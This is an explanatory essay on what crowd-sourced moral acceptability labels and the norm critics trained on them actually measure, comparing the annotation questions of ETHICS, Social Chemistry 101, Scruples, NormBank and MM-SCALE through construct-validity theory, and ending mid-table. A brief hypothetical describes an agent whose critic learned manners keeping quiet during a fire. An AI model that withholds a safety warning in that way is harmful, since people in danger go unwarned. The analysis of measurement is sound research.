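# What crowd-sourced moral acceptability labels actually measure

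## Acceptability labels, the critics trained on them, and what validity means

An acceptability label is a short verdict on an act, such as "wrong", "bad", "okay" or "unacceptable", usually from a paid online worker. Researchers in natural language processing have gathered many thousands of these labels and trained language models to reproduce them. Some have used the models to judge text or to penalise software agents for their actions. How much we can trust such a model depends on what the labels measure, and the same label can stand for several different judgments.

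Workers can give an action the same acceptability label for different reasons. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gives "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" as an example of a rule-of-thumb, a short sentence that joins an action to a judgment. A worker who labels this action "unacceptable" may think that waking the neighbours wrongs them, that it is bad manners, or that it breaks a local custom or a noise law. The worker may also have no opinion and be guessing what the neighbours would think, or may run a blender every morning but choose the label a considerate person would choose.

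### What "unacceptable" can mean

A construct is the property that a measurement aims to capture. Each reading of the blender verdict corresponds to a different one.

Moral wrongness is the most demanding thing the labels could measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines morality, in the normative sense, as a code of conduct that anyone who meets certain conditions, almost always including rationality, would accept. If running a blender at 5am is wrong in this sense, it is wrong whatever the annotators think, and all of them could be mistaken.

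A convention is a standard that holds because a group or an authority has adopted it, and that could have been different. Telling conventions from moral standards is harder than it sounds. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood proposes looking at the grounds of the judgment. A conventional judgment is grounded in a social practice, and a moral one is not. A judgment can still be moral if a practice only creates the conditions in which a moral principle applies, as a review of Southwood's paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains. Sleeping at 5am is a social practice, for example, but an annotator may object to running a blender then because waking people harms them. That reason would also count against running it at noon in a building full of night-shift nurses, while "we keep quiet until seven here" would not.

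An act is polite if it shows other people the consideration that manners require. Many rules of politeness are conventions, but many conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, have little to do with manners. A person can break a rule of etiquette without harming anyone, for example by using the wrong fork, and can also commit fraud politely. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) leaves etiquette out of its survey of moral datasets because impolite behaviour is not the same as morally wrong behaviour.

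Legality depends on whether an act breaks a rule that a state has enacted or its courts recognise. Making the same noise near sleeping people can be legal in one city and illegal in the next.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes injunctive norms, which are what people in a group approve or disapprove of, from descriptive norms, which are what they commonly do. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. To separate them, the psychologists scattered handbills and cups over the floor of a hospital car park, so that littering looked common there even though society at large disapproved of it. Similarly, if half the households on a street run juicers before dawn and everybody resents the noise, running one at that hour fits the descriptive norm but violates the injunctive norm.

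An injunctive norm is a fact about a group, so an annotator can be wrong about it. Perceived approval is the annotator's estimate of what other people would approve of, which can differ from the annotator's own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. If those landlords were asked whether renting to such a couple is "acceptable", their answers would depend on whose opinion they thought the question was about.

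Finally, the label may partly reflect social desirability bias, the tendency of respondents to give answers that make them look good. Unlike the other candidates, this bias comes from the act of answering rather than from anything about the blender or the neighbours.

For most acts, these constructs all imply the same label. Setman and Kelly (2020) count both rules against theft and rules about how close to stand in conversation as social norms, and "unacceptable" applies just as easily to violations of either. Stealing the neighbour's blender is wrong, illegal, rude, widely condemned and fairly uncommon, so we can't tell from a label on it which construct the annotator had in mind. A discriminating item, a test case for which two constructs imply opposite labels, helps separate them. For example, running a blender at 5am while the neighbours are all away is illegal if the noise law still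 applies, but it disturbs nobody.

### From labels to a norm critic

A norm critic is a model that scores text or actions as acceptable or not. Building one starts with a list of short descriptions of acts. Workers read them and give their verdicts, and the researchers store each verdict as a number, say 1 for "unacceptable" and 0 for "acceptable". They then take a language model that has already learned the general patterns of English and continue its training on these pairs of text and verdict, a step known as fine-tuning. For each text the model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training typically adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average, where *y* is the stored verdict:

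loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If a fraction *q* of the workers would call an act unacceptable, and the critic predicts that answer with probability *p*, the average loss on that act is −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], which is lowest when *p* = *q*. So the ideal critic, with unlimited data, gives the probability that a worker from the same pool, reading the same instructions, would answer "unacceptable". Wrongness, custom and law affect the score only as far as they affected the workers' answers.

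The score also doesn't measure how serious a wrong is. If 95 workers in 100 object to the blender and 50 in 100 object to some disputed medical decision, the blender gets the higher score, even if everyone who objects to the medical decision thinks it monstrous.

Some models generate their verdicts as text. Forbes and colleagues trained one to predict each next word of the workers' sentences, so that it could generate new rules-of-thumb for situations outside its training data. The training target is again what a worker would be likely to write.

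Developers can use a critic's score in two ways. To filter text, they set a threshold and discard or rewrite any sentence that scores above it. To steer an agent that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, they lower the reward whenever the critic gives an action a high score. The agent's behavior then depends on which construct the critic has learned. If the critic has mostly learned manners, the agent might learn to keep quiet at 5am even when it should warn people of a fire.

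### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different annotators, give the same answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, who brought these ideas from the social sciences to computer science, begin with a person's height. Each reading of a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

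*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles won't remove the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, makes the same distinction in general terms, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

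Reliability and validity can fail independently. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a failure of reliability by retelling the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also describe a failure of validity in American healthcare models that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Even if the bills were correct, the models understated the needs of Black patients in particular, because patients with poor access to care run up smaller bills for the same illness.

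Labels can be reliable without being valid. If a hundred workers all answer a question about manners, their label will be very stable but inaccurate as a measure of moral wrongness, and hiring a hundred more will not help. The label might still measure manners well. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives this as a reason to distinguish invalidity from unreliability, since an instrument that measures the wrong thing may be usable for something else, whereas an unreliable one needs a better practical design.

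Checking the labels against the right answers would require an answer key. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed construct validity for cases where none exists. They imagine a psychologist who tests for "compulsive rigidity" by counting dots in a patient's drawing, and who checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the number of dots. Similarly, anyone who proposes to check crowdworkers against moral philosophers has to show that the philosophers are better judges, though they may well be.

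Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is to specify what the construct should and should not be related to, which they call a nomological network, and then check whether the measurements fit it. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might just as well measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. By the same reasoning, if "unacceptable" means morally wrong, an acceptability label should change when the harm changes but not when only the local custom changes.

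This works only for people who share the construct. Cronbach and Meehl observe that someone who takes "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault will not accept evidence about repressed hostility. The meaning of "moral" is at least as disputed. Some traditions in measurement therefore require a single agreed understanding of a construct before anyone speaks of validity. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. Their rule is more workable here, since people do not seem close to agreeing on what morality is.

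### What counts as evidence

Evidence about validity can come from the items themselves. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, warns that a test may leave out important parts of the construct or measure things unrelated to it. Items drawn only from quarrels between flatmates would leave out most of morality, and long, tangled items would partly measure how well the workers read. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, ask this kind of question about a widely used moral dataset.

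Better still, a researcher can study how people arrive at their answers. Messick suggests having respondents think aloud. A worker who mutters "isn't there a noise law?" is considering the law when judging acceptability. Cronbach and Meehl suggest an experiment in which the researcher changes the directions and sees whether the scores change. If people score very differently when told to be truthful than when told to impress an employer, the scores can reflect a stable trait only to a limited extent. Researchers can test an acceptability question the same way, by asking for the worker's own view, other people's views, or the application of a written rule.

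Validity is traditionally judged by how a measure relates to other measures. It should agree with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement is weak evidence if the other measures share its flaw. Two systems that predict crime from arrest records will agree with each other, but both will miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Two sets of labels from similar workers answering similar questions could also agree because they share a flaw.

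A measure should also not pick up constructs it is not meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate this roughly. Their example assumes that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, squaring the correlation gives 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation that cannot be creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, at least 36 per cent probably is creativity, so the true share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. This calculation does not transfer neatly to moral labels, because wrongness and illegality are not independent. Legislators ban many acts because they are wrong, so the labels should correlate with the law to some extent even if annotators never think about it. This is a good reason to prefer discriminating items to overall correlations.

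Messick also counts the consequences of using a measure as evidence about its validity. Some specialists object that this makes the concept too broad, though Messick counts a bad outcome against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. The agent that keeps quiet during the fire is such a case if its developers wanted to measure wrongness but measured manners instead. If they meant to measure manners, the bad outcome came from their plan and doesn't count against the measure's validity.

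Messick applies validity to the interpretation of a score and the actions taken on it, so a set of labels can be called valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation or use. "Most of these workers find early blending unacceptable" and "an agent should not blend early" are two interpretations of the same data, and the second needs far more support.

### Describing judgments and saying what is right

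Philosophers make the same distinction between descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right or wrong without taking sides, and normative ethics, which asks what is right or wrong. Forbes and colleagues describe their own work as descriptive, a record of the norms people hold.

In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology. They objected that several papers meant to describe moral judgments, including Social Chemistry, end up making them once their models assess new situations. This objection is slightly too broad, because a prediction of what workers would say about an unfamiliar act is still a description. It becomes a moral judgment when someone treats it as the verdict, for instance by penalising an agent because of it. Clausen and colleagues argue that reporting a model's "accuracy" on crowdworkers'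 labels also treats those labels as the moral truth, and they prefer the word "agreement".

There is still a case for treating people's condemnation of an act as evidence that it is wrong. Moral theories conflict, so a developer who starts from a theory has to pick one, and what nearly everybody condemns is often wrong. The second reason is a moral premise, however, and collecting more labels would not support it, only show more precisely what people condemn.

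## What annotators were asked in the main datasets

The question annotators were asked helps show what a label measures, and annotators for the main datasets did very different tasks. Some made up an act to fit a verdict, some restated a verdict another worker had reached, and others voted on who was to blame in a quarrel.

### Acts written to fit a verdict

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. Four of its five parts are named after justice, virtue, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and utilitarianism (the view that only well-being matters in itself). The fifth, commonsense morality, comes closest to a collection of acceptability labels. It has about 10,000 short scenarios written by workers on Amazon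 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about 11,000 longer ones from the web forum Reddit.

For the short scenarios, each worker wrote one in which the narrator does something "clearly wrong" and another in which the narrator does not. The two had to be worded similarly, which makes it harder for a model to tell them apart by vocabulary alone. As an example of a difference a model should notice, Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a penny lying on the street, which people may usually take, with cash in a wallet lying there, which they may not. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers dropped any scenario on which too few workers agreed.

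The "clearly wrong" class is narrow, and the other class contains everything else, including heroic acts, dull ones and acts that might well be wrong. A low score from a critic trained on these labels therefore means only that the act doesn't look flagrantly wrong. The instruction also favours acts that are wrong on every reading. A worker asked to invent something clearly wrong will probably think of theft or cruelty before a harmless breach of custom, and the researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it, because the labels are meant for ordinary circumstances. The resulting labels are clean, but few items distinguish one moral view from another.

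Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They first say it tests knowledge of what should be, unlike earlier commonsense tests, which cover knowledge of what is. The model has to predict whether the narrator clearly "should not" have acted that way. A little later they call the task a difficult variation of sentiment prediction. Ordinary sentiment prediction classifies a reaction that somebody has already expressed, such as a film review, whereas here the model predicts whether people would react positively or negatively to the described act.

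The second description fits the labels better, because how people would react to an act is a fact about those people. The labels count as knowledge of what should be only if people's reactions are a good guide to what should be, and the writing task gives no evidence about whether they are.

Other parts of ETHICS shift the point of view more openly. For the utilitarian part, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States, regardless of their own tastes. In the justice part, an explanation counts as "reasonable" if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. The task in the virtue part is to identify which character trait a scenario displays. In one scenario, a man holds a lift door open with his foot for somebody running towards it, and the candidate traits include "polite" and "rude", so good manners count as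 a virtue in the benchmark.

Moral Stories, a 2021 dataset, also begins with the verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), which reused the dataset, describes stories of seven sentences. The first is a norm from Social Chemistry 101. A worker then wrote a situation, an intention, one action that fulfils the intention and follows the norm, another that fulfils it but breaks the norm, and a consequence for each action. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and wants to release his frustration, so he goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags.

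"Moral" here means that the action follows the norm at the top of the story, and the label records what the writer intended the action to be. If the norm is a rule of etiquette, the action that breaks it is labeled "immoral" because of its place in the template. An advantage of this design is that both actions serve the same intention in the same situation, so they differ mainly in whether they follow the norm, and a model can't succeed just by spotting bad goals.

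Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, gave workers a setting, a behaviour and three labels, and asked for circumstances in which each label would apply. For example, a worker might answer that spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, or from a patient who is just checking in. The resulting dataset contains 155,000 norms, each tied to particular roles, ages, places or times.

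The three labels are "expected", "okay" and "unexpected". Each definition combines an injunctive norm (what people should do) with a descriptive norm (what people usually do). Expected behaviour is "required by duty or anticipated with high probability". Okay behaviour is permitted or moderately probable. Unexpected behaviour is "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability". Driving slightly over the limit on an empty motorway is forbidden but very probable, so it fits both "expected" and "unexpected". Giving a kidney to a stranger is so rare that it would be labelled "unexpected", the same label given to taboo behaviour.

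Ziems and colleagues say they aim to describe regularities in social life, not to collect moral judgments. Their annotators could therefore be wrong about the facts. One worker, probably familiar with the tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year. Another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected, but that label does not indicate a moral objection.

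### Rules-of-thumb and the questions about them

Social Chemistry 101 split the work into two stages. In the first, Forbes and colleagues showed workers a one-sentence situation and asked them to write one to five rules of thumb about it. The 104,000 situations came from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of simple everyday stories, and the workers wrote 292,000 rules.

Under the guidelines, workers had to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to judge an action, make sense without the situation, and apply to other situations. For a post about a husband's dream boat, "Boats are expensive" fails because it doesn't judge an action, while "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" passes. For a post about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, a rule about last Tuesday is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague. An acceptable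 rule is that people usually needn't tip cashiers in shops.

Workers could choose the judgment word in each rule, so they called things wrong, rude, mean, understandable or normal. The guidelines give "It's normal to be stressed out by exams" as an example of a good answer. "Normal" could mean that most students feel this way or that there is nothing wrong with it. The guidelines also describe the rules as "cultural expectations", which encourages workers to write what people around them think rather than their own opinion.

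In the second stage a worker, usually a different one, picked out the action in the rule and answered a series of questions. The first asks "What category best fits this RoT?" (RoT means rule-of-thumb). The options are morality or ethics, social norms, advice, and "it is what it is", which covers remarks such as "It is nice to be tall". Workers could tick any number of these, though the instructions encouraged them to pick the best one or two. This question comes closest to asking which construct a rule belongs to. But Forbes and colleagues warn that the lines between the categories are not always clear, and they trained their models on all the rules, regardless of category.

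Annotators also chose which moral foundations fit the rule. These are five areas of concern, such as care and fairness, that one psychological theory says underlie all human moralities. Each option came with an example, and the examples mix morals and manners. Copying answers in an exam is described as "wrong", while a cheerleader booing her own team and an employee walking away while the boss is talking are both described as "rude".

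The label that most resembles an acceptability verdict is the social judgment, on a scale of five points:

| Point on the scale | Description given to workers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | "Spiteful, malicious, or insulting" | Slashing tyres |
| Bad | "Frowned upon, rude, unkind, bad" | Littering |
| Expected / OK | "Normal; generally expected by society" | Arriving at work punctually |
| Good | "Kind of considerate" | Giving a friend a lift to catch a flight |
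| Very good | "Generous, self-sacrificing, perhaps even heroic" | Paying for a hard-up neighbour's food shopping |

The standard changes from one point on the scale to the next. The bottom concerns malice, a motive. "Bad" combines other people's disapproval, manners and kindness. The middle point refers to what society expects, and the top two describe how much the person gives. The same action can therefore fit two points. If every firm in a trade pays its cleaners two months late, paying late is "bad" because it is unkind and "expected" because it is normal in that trade.

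The middle point, "Expected / OK", also covers both what society insists on, such as showing up to work on time, and what it merely allows, such as wearing a hat. A step along the scale therefore does not mean more or less of any one property, although Forbes and colleagues plot it as numbers from −2 to 2, with a caution that the plots are only illustrative.

The wording of the question matters even more than the wording of the scale. Workers are asked "Which best matches the RoT's original judgment" of the action, and the instructions tell them to transcribe the rule-writer's intent "rather than pick their own". A worker who sees nothing wrong with running a blender early in the morning still has to choose "bad" if the rule calls it rude. Forbes and colleagues did this for a good reason, to preserve controversial opinions that a second worker might otherwise overrule. As a result, the answer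 measures how a worker interprets the word "rude", and agreement between two workers shows only that they interpret it the same way.

The guidelines asked the rule-writer for cultural expectations. Forbes and colleagues say the social judgment aims to capture subjective moral judgment, but neither stage plainly asks workers what they think of the act. Many writers surely gave their own views anyway, but the labels don't show which ones did.

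The next question asks workers "What portion of people probably agree" with the judgment, with answers from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. Workers could supposedly record their own disagreement here, but the question works poorly for that because it asks about perceived approval. A worker who rejects a rule but believes that nearly everybody else accepts it has to tick the highest box. That box is described as "Universally true", which confuses widespread agreement with correctness.

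Two further questions ask about law and social pressure. The first asks how legal the action is "where you live", with "illegal", "legal" and an intermediate option for offences that the authorities often tolerate, such as using a phone while driving. The second asks "How much cultural pressure do you (or those you know) feel" about the action, and workers answer according to their own feelings. Forbes and colleagues link legality to prescriptive norms (what one ought to do) and pressure to descriptive norms (what one is socially influenced to do). Under Cialdini and colleagues' definitions, however, the pressure question concerns injunctive norms, because its options describe what a culture encourages or discourages, not what people commonly do.

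The pressure question also reuses wording from the judgment scale. "Bad" covers acts that are "frowned upon", and the strongest pressure against an act means that the culture "frowns upon" it. Some of the overlap between the two answers would therefore come from the wording, even if the two questions measured separate things.

### Votes about who is in the wrong

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) took both stories and verdicts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?". People describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and other users reply with a standard abbreviation for their verdict. The researchers collected 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 such judgments. In a sample of the data, users blamed the other person in 54.4 per cent of the votes, the poster in 29.8 per cent, everybody in 4.8 per cent and nobody in 8.9 per cent. In the remaining 2.1 per cent, they asked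 for more information.

In these votes, users assign fault to people, which is different from judging an act. In one anecdote, the author tells a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before he can speak. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven voters judged the salesperson to be in the wrong. Some of them may have agreed that the author was rude but still thought an uninvited caller had no grounds for complaint. Lourie and colleagues take being "in the wrong" to mean breaking ethical norms, but the forum's name invites users to judge whether someone behaved obnoxiously, which people can do while staying within their rights.

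Voters can also read other comments before they reply, although the reply form comes first on the page. A vote may therefore partly reflect what earlier commenters said.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the long scenarios in ETHICS from the same forum, but they added up the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted the people who gave a verdict in direct replies to the post. People may have upvoted a comment because they agreed with its verdict or because they found it funny. Forbes and colleagues used about 30,000 post titles from the forum, which Lourie and colleagues had collected, and ignored the votes. The same dispute can therefore appear in several datasets with labels that measure different things.

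The other part of Scruples consists of 10,000 pairs of actions. Lourie and colleagues shortened the titles of the anecdotes to phrases, paired them at random, and had five Mechanical Turk workers pick the action they found less ethical. The researchers used comparisons because, unlike yes-or-no labels, they can show how serious an act is. For example, they observe that saying "thank you" is good but not harming others is imperative.

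A comparison can't show whether either action is wrong, though. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers chose the library request as the worse action. Neither action seems unethical, and a worker who must choose anyway may well judge by manners, or by how annoyed they imagine the other people would be. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairing often produces comparisons in which neither action is clearly worse.

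### A direct question about moral acceptability

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed annotators an image and a written action and asked, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" Answers run from 1, "morally unacceptable", to 5, "morally acceptable". The dataset contains 21,977 actions across 8,444 images, and each action's score is normally the mean of three ratings.

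The question contains the word "morally" and does not mention society, the law or other people, so annotators appear to be asked for their own moral view. The highest rating is "acceptable", so rescuing a stranger and sitting on a bench should both get a 5, whereas they would be two points apart on the Social Chemistry scale.

The word "morally" also doesn't guarantee that annotators consider only morals. In one example, a person who has overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. According to Park and colleagues, the action sounds dangerous from the text alone, but less so with the image, which shows a worried-looking older adult in a public place in daytime. Annotators rated the action neutral. It poses little risk to anyone but the drinker, so the neutral rating may mean that annotators found it unwise rather than immoral.

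Park and colleagues also asked annotators whether they based their verdict on the text, the image or both. This is a small step towards the evidence about people's reasoning that Messick recommends. The answers show where annotators found the relevant facts, but not which standard they applied to them.

The annotation software may also have influenced the ratings. A model predicted a rating for each action, and the software asked annotators to confirm any rating that differed from the prediction by at least one point. The model could not change a rating, but annotators who agreed with it were not prompted to reconsider, so any effect of the prompts would probably be to pull scores towards the model's predictions. Park and colleagues say that their results concern agreement with English-speaking annotators from the United States and Britain, not universal moral correctness.

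### How Jiang and colleagues merged the labels

Jiang and colleagues combined several of these datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank (unrelated to NormBank), which has about 1.7 million examples, to train a model called Delphi. Delphi takes a description of an act and returns a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude", so every source label had to fit this format.

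For Social Chemistry, the class came from the social judgment and the phrase from the rule-writer's own words. The researchers reduced the five-point judgment scale to three classes, so littering and slashing tyres presumably received the same class. They labelled the moral actions in Moral Stories "good" and the immoral ones "bad". The short scenarios in ETHICS had no phrases, so the researchers sampled phrases that matched the labels from a handwritten list. They also added the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains social media posts labelled for offensiveness. They turned each post into an act of saying or posting it, and labelled the act "bad" if the post was offensive or lewd.

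The Norm Bank preserves the rough direction of the crowdworkers' judgments but not their meaning, although Jiang and colleagues say it inherits the judgments as they stand. For example, the original label for the ETHICS scenario "I used the food with permission" could only have meant that the act was not clearly wrong, but the answer in the Norm Bank is "It's good". Similarly, "bad" can now mean that a worker wrote the action to break a norm, that a post was lewd, or that another worker took "rude" to mean "bad".

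In a second format, Delphi judges whether a moral statement is correct. The researchers took a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", produced a reversed version, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to answer yes to the first and no to the second. Each answer is based on one worker's account of what people expect, though the researchers describe it as showing whether "general society" agrees with the statement. They describe no step that uses the workers' estimates of how many people would agree with the rule.

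Social Chemistry supplied about 87 per cent of the Norm Bank's examples, including 971,620 in the first format and all 477,514 in the second. ETHICS contributed just over 1 per cent. The Norm Bank therefore consists mostly of restated rules-of-thumb, and its labels carry over the mixed standards of the Social Chemistry scale.

The scoring removed more of the differences. For their two-way accuracy figures, Jiang and colleagues combined the positive and discretionary labels because the line between them is often unclear. They also sorted about 1,000 verdict phrases into positive and negative, so "it's good" and "you should" count as the same answer. A model that answers "it's rude" where the worker wrote "it's wrong" should therefore lose no accuracy. This is reasonable if a developer needs only a rough signal of approval or disapproval, but you can't tell from a high score whether the model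 has learned moral judgments or rules of etiquette.

### The questions side by side

The table lists the main tasks, whose point of view annotators were asked to give in each, and the construct that the wording suggests. The last column is an interpretation of the instructions, and annotators may have answered a different question from the one they were asked.

| Dataset and task | Question or instruction | Perspective asked for | Construct suggested |
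|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short scenarios | Write one "clearly wrong" act and one that is not | The writer's, with a check by other workers | Obvious wrongness |
| ETHICS, long scenarios | Was the author of the post in the wrong? | Forum users' own | Fault in a conflict |
| Social Chemistry, rules | Explain the basics of good and bad behaviour | The culture's, as the writer sees it | Moral and social norms together |
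| Social Chemistry, judgment | Which option "best matches" the rule's judgment? | The rule-writer's | Disapproval, manners, kindness and custom together |
| Social Chemistry, agreement | "What portion of people probably agree"? | Other people's | Perceived approval |
| Social Chemistry, legality | How legal is it "where you live"? | The law's, as the worker knows it | Legality |
| Social Chemistry, pressure | How much cultural pressure do you, or those you know, feel? | The worker's and their acquaintances' | Injunctive norm |
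| Scruples, anecdotes | Who is in the wrong? | Forum users' own | Fault in a conflict |
| Scruples, pairs | Which action is less ethical? | The worker's | Relative wrongness |
| Moral Stories | Write one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it | That of the given norm | Compliance with a norm |
| NormBank | When is this behaviour expected, okay or unexpected? | Society's | Injunctive and descriptive norms together |
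| MM-SCALE | "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" | The annotator's own | Moral acceptability |

### How far the same material has spread

Clausen and colleagues identified 45 datasets for assessing the moral judgments of language models. At most 24 of these, just over half, descend from the early datasets ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry. Clausen and colleagues write that the "vast majority" can be traced back to these three, but their table lists only 27 of the 45 as derived from one another, and the 27 include the three originals.

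Clausen and colleagues distinguish scenarios, the descriptions of what somebody did, from labels, the judgments on them. What a dataset inherits from an earlier one depends on whether it reuses the scenarios, the labels or both. Jiang and colleagues reused both, so their dataset kept the quirks of the original questions. Park and colleagues based their images on situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank but collected new ratings, and so avoided the old wording. Reusing scenarios can still narrow a dataset, because it repeats the same kinds of quarrels between friends, couples and relatives. Clausen and colleagues also object that Reddit's users are mainly young men in North America, which matters most where Reddit votes serve as labels.

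The survey also checked whether each dataset's builders had explained the ethical theory behind it. The test was lenient, counting a theory as "defined" if the paper offered anything beyond its name. One dataset passed with the sentence "Justice is another core ethical principle that handles fairness and equal treatment". Nine datasets still failed, and eight more specified no theoretical basis. Most of the 45 passed, but Clausen and colleagues conclude that the underlying assumptions remain vague in the majority of them.

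To interpret an acceptability label, a reader needs to know whose judgment the annotator was reporting and what should make the answer change. A definition of justice would not settle what the label measures. Ziems and colleagues say they were recording regularities in behaviour, which is more helpful than the name of a moral theory, although their definitions of the labels do not fully match this.

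## Why agreement among annotators does not show which construct is measured

Dataset builders often check a label by seeing whether several annotators agree on it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. Two workers who read the same sentence and answer the same question are using almost identical methods, so their agreement is evidence only of reliability.

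### A model of a single label

Suppose an annotator weighs several standards before answering. The following equation gives *yᵢⱼ*, how strongly annotator *j* disapproves of act *i*:

*yᵢⱼ* = *aMᵢ* + *bCᵢ* + *cLᵢ* + *dOᵢ* + *uⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

*M* is +1 if the act is morally wrong and −1 if it isn't. *C* and *L* do the same for breaking a convention and breaking the law, and *O* stands for any other standard, such as politeness. The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are how much each standard matters to the answer. The annotator's bias, *u*, is a general tendency to be strict or lenient, and *e* is random noise. The annotator answers "unacceptable" if *y* is above zero. In this model, the sizes of the weights determine which construct the label measures.

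If an act is both wrong and illegal, or neither, then *M* = *L*, and the morality and law terms add up to (*a* + *c*)*M*. Labels on such acts can be used to estimate the sum of the weights, but not each weight. An annotator who cares only about morality (*a* = 1, *c* = 0) and one who cares only about the law (*a* = 0, *c* = 1) would label every such act the same way. If morality and law conflict, then *L* = −*M*, and the terms add up to (*a* − *c*)*M*, which gives the difference between the weights. Estimating both weights therefore requires both kinds of act. Without any conflicts, hiring more annotators averages out the noise and the bias but still yields only *a* + *c*.

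With only a few conflicting acts, researchers can estimate the weights, but not precisely. The uncertainty about *a* − *c* depends on the number of conflicting acts, regardless of how many other acts the dataset contains. Losing 80 of 100 conflicting acts increases that uncertainty by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Researchers also need a source for *M* and *L* other than the label. They can look up the law, and they can ask annotators about each standard separately. The ratings in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) suggest that people can judge the standards separately.

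The standards mostly coincide in Social Chemistry 101. Forbes and colleagues plotted the goodness or badness of each action, scaled by how many people supposedly agree, against the cultural pressure for or against it. The actions fall roughly along a line, with illegal ones clustered at the end that workers marked as bad and strongly discouraged. Some actions fall off the line, including morally charged ones that carry no cultural pressure and morally neutral ones that carry a lot.

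### Campbell and Fiske's test

Campbell and Fiske saw a similar problem in personality tests. A score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, so two tests can correlate because their traits are related or because they share a method. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits do.

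A test can therefore fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a "social intelligence" test whose parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Those parts correlated more strongly with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Another of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The table gives the correlations, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

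| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

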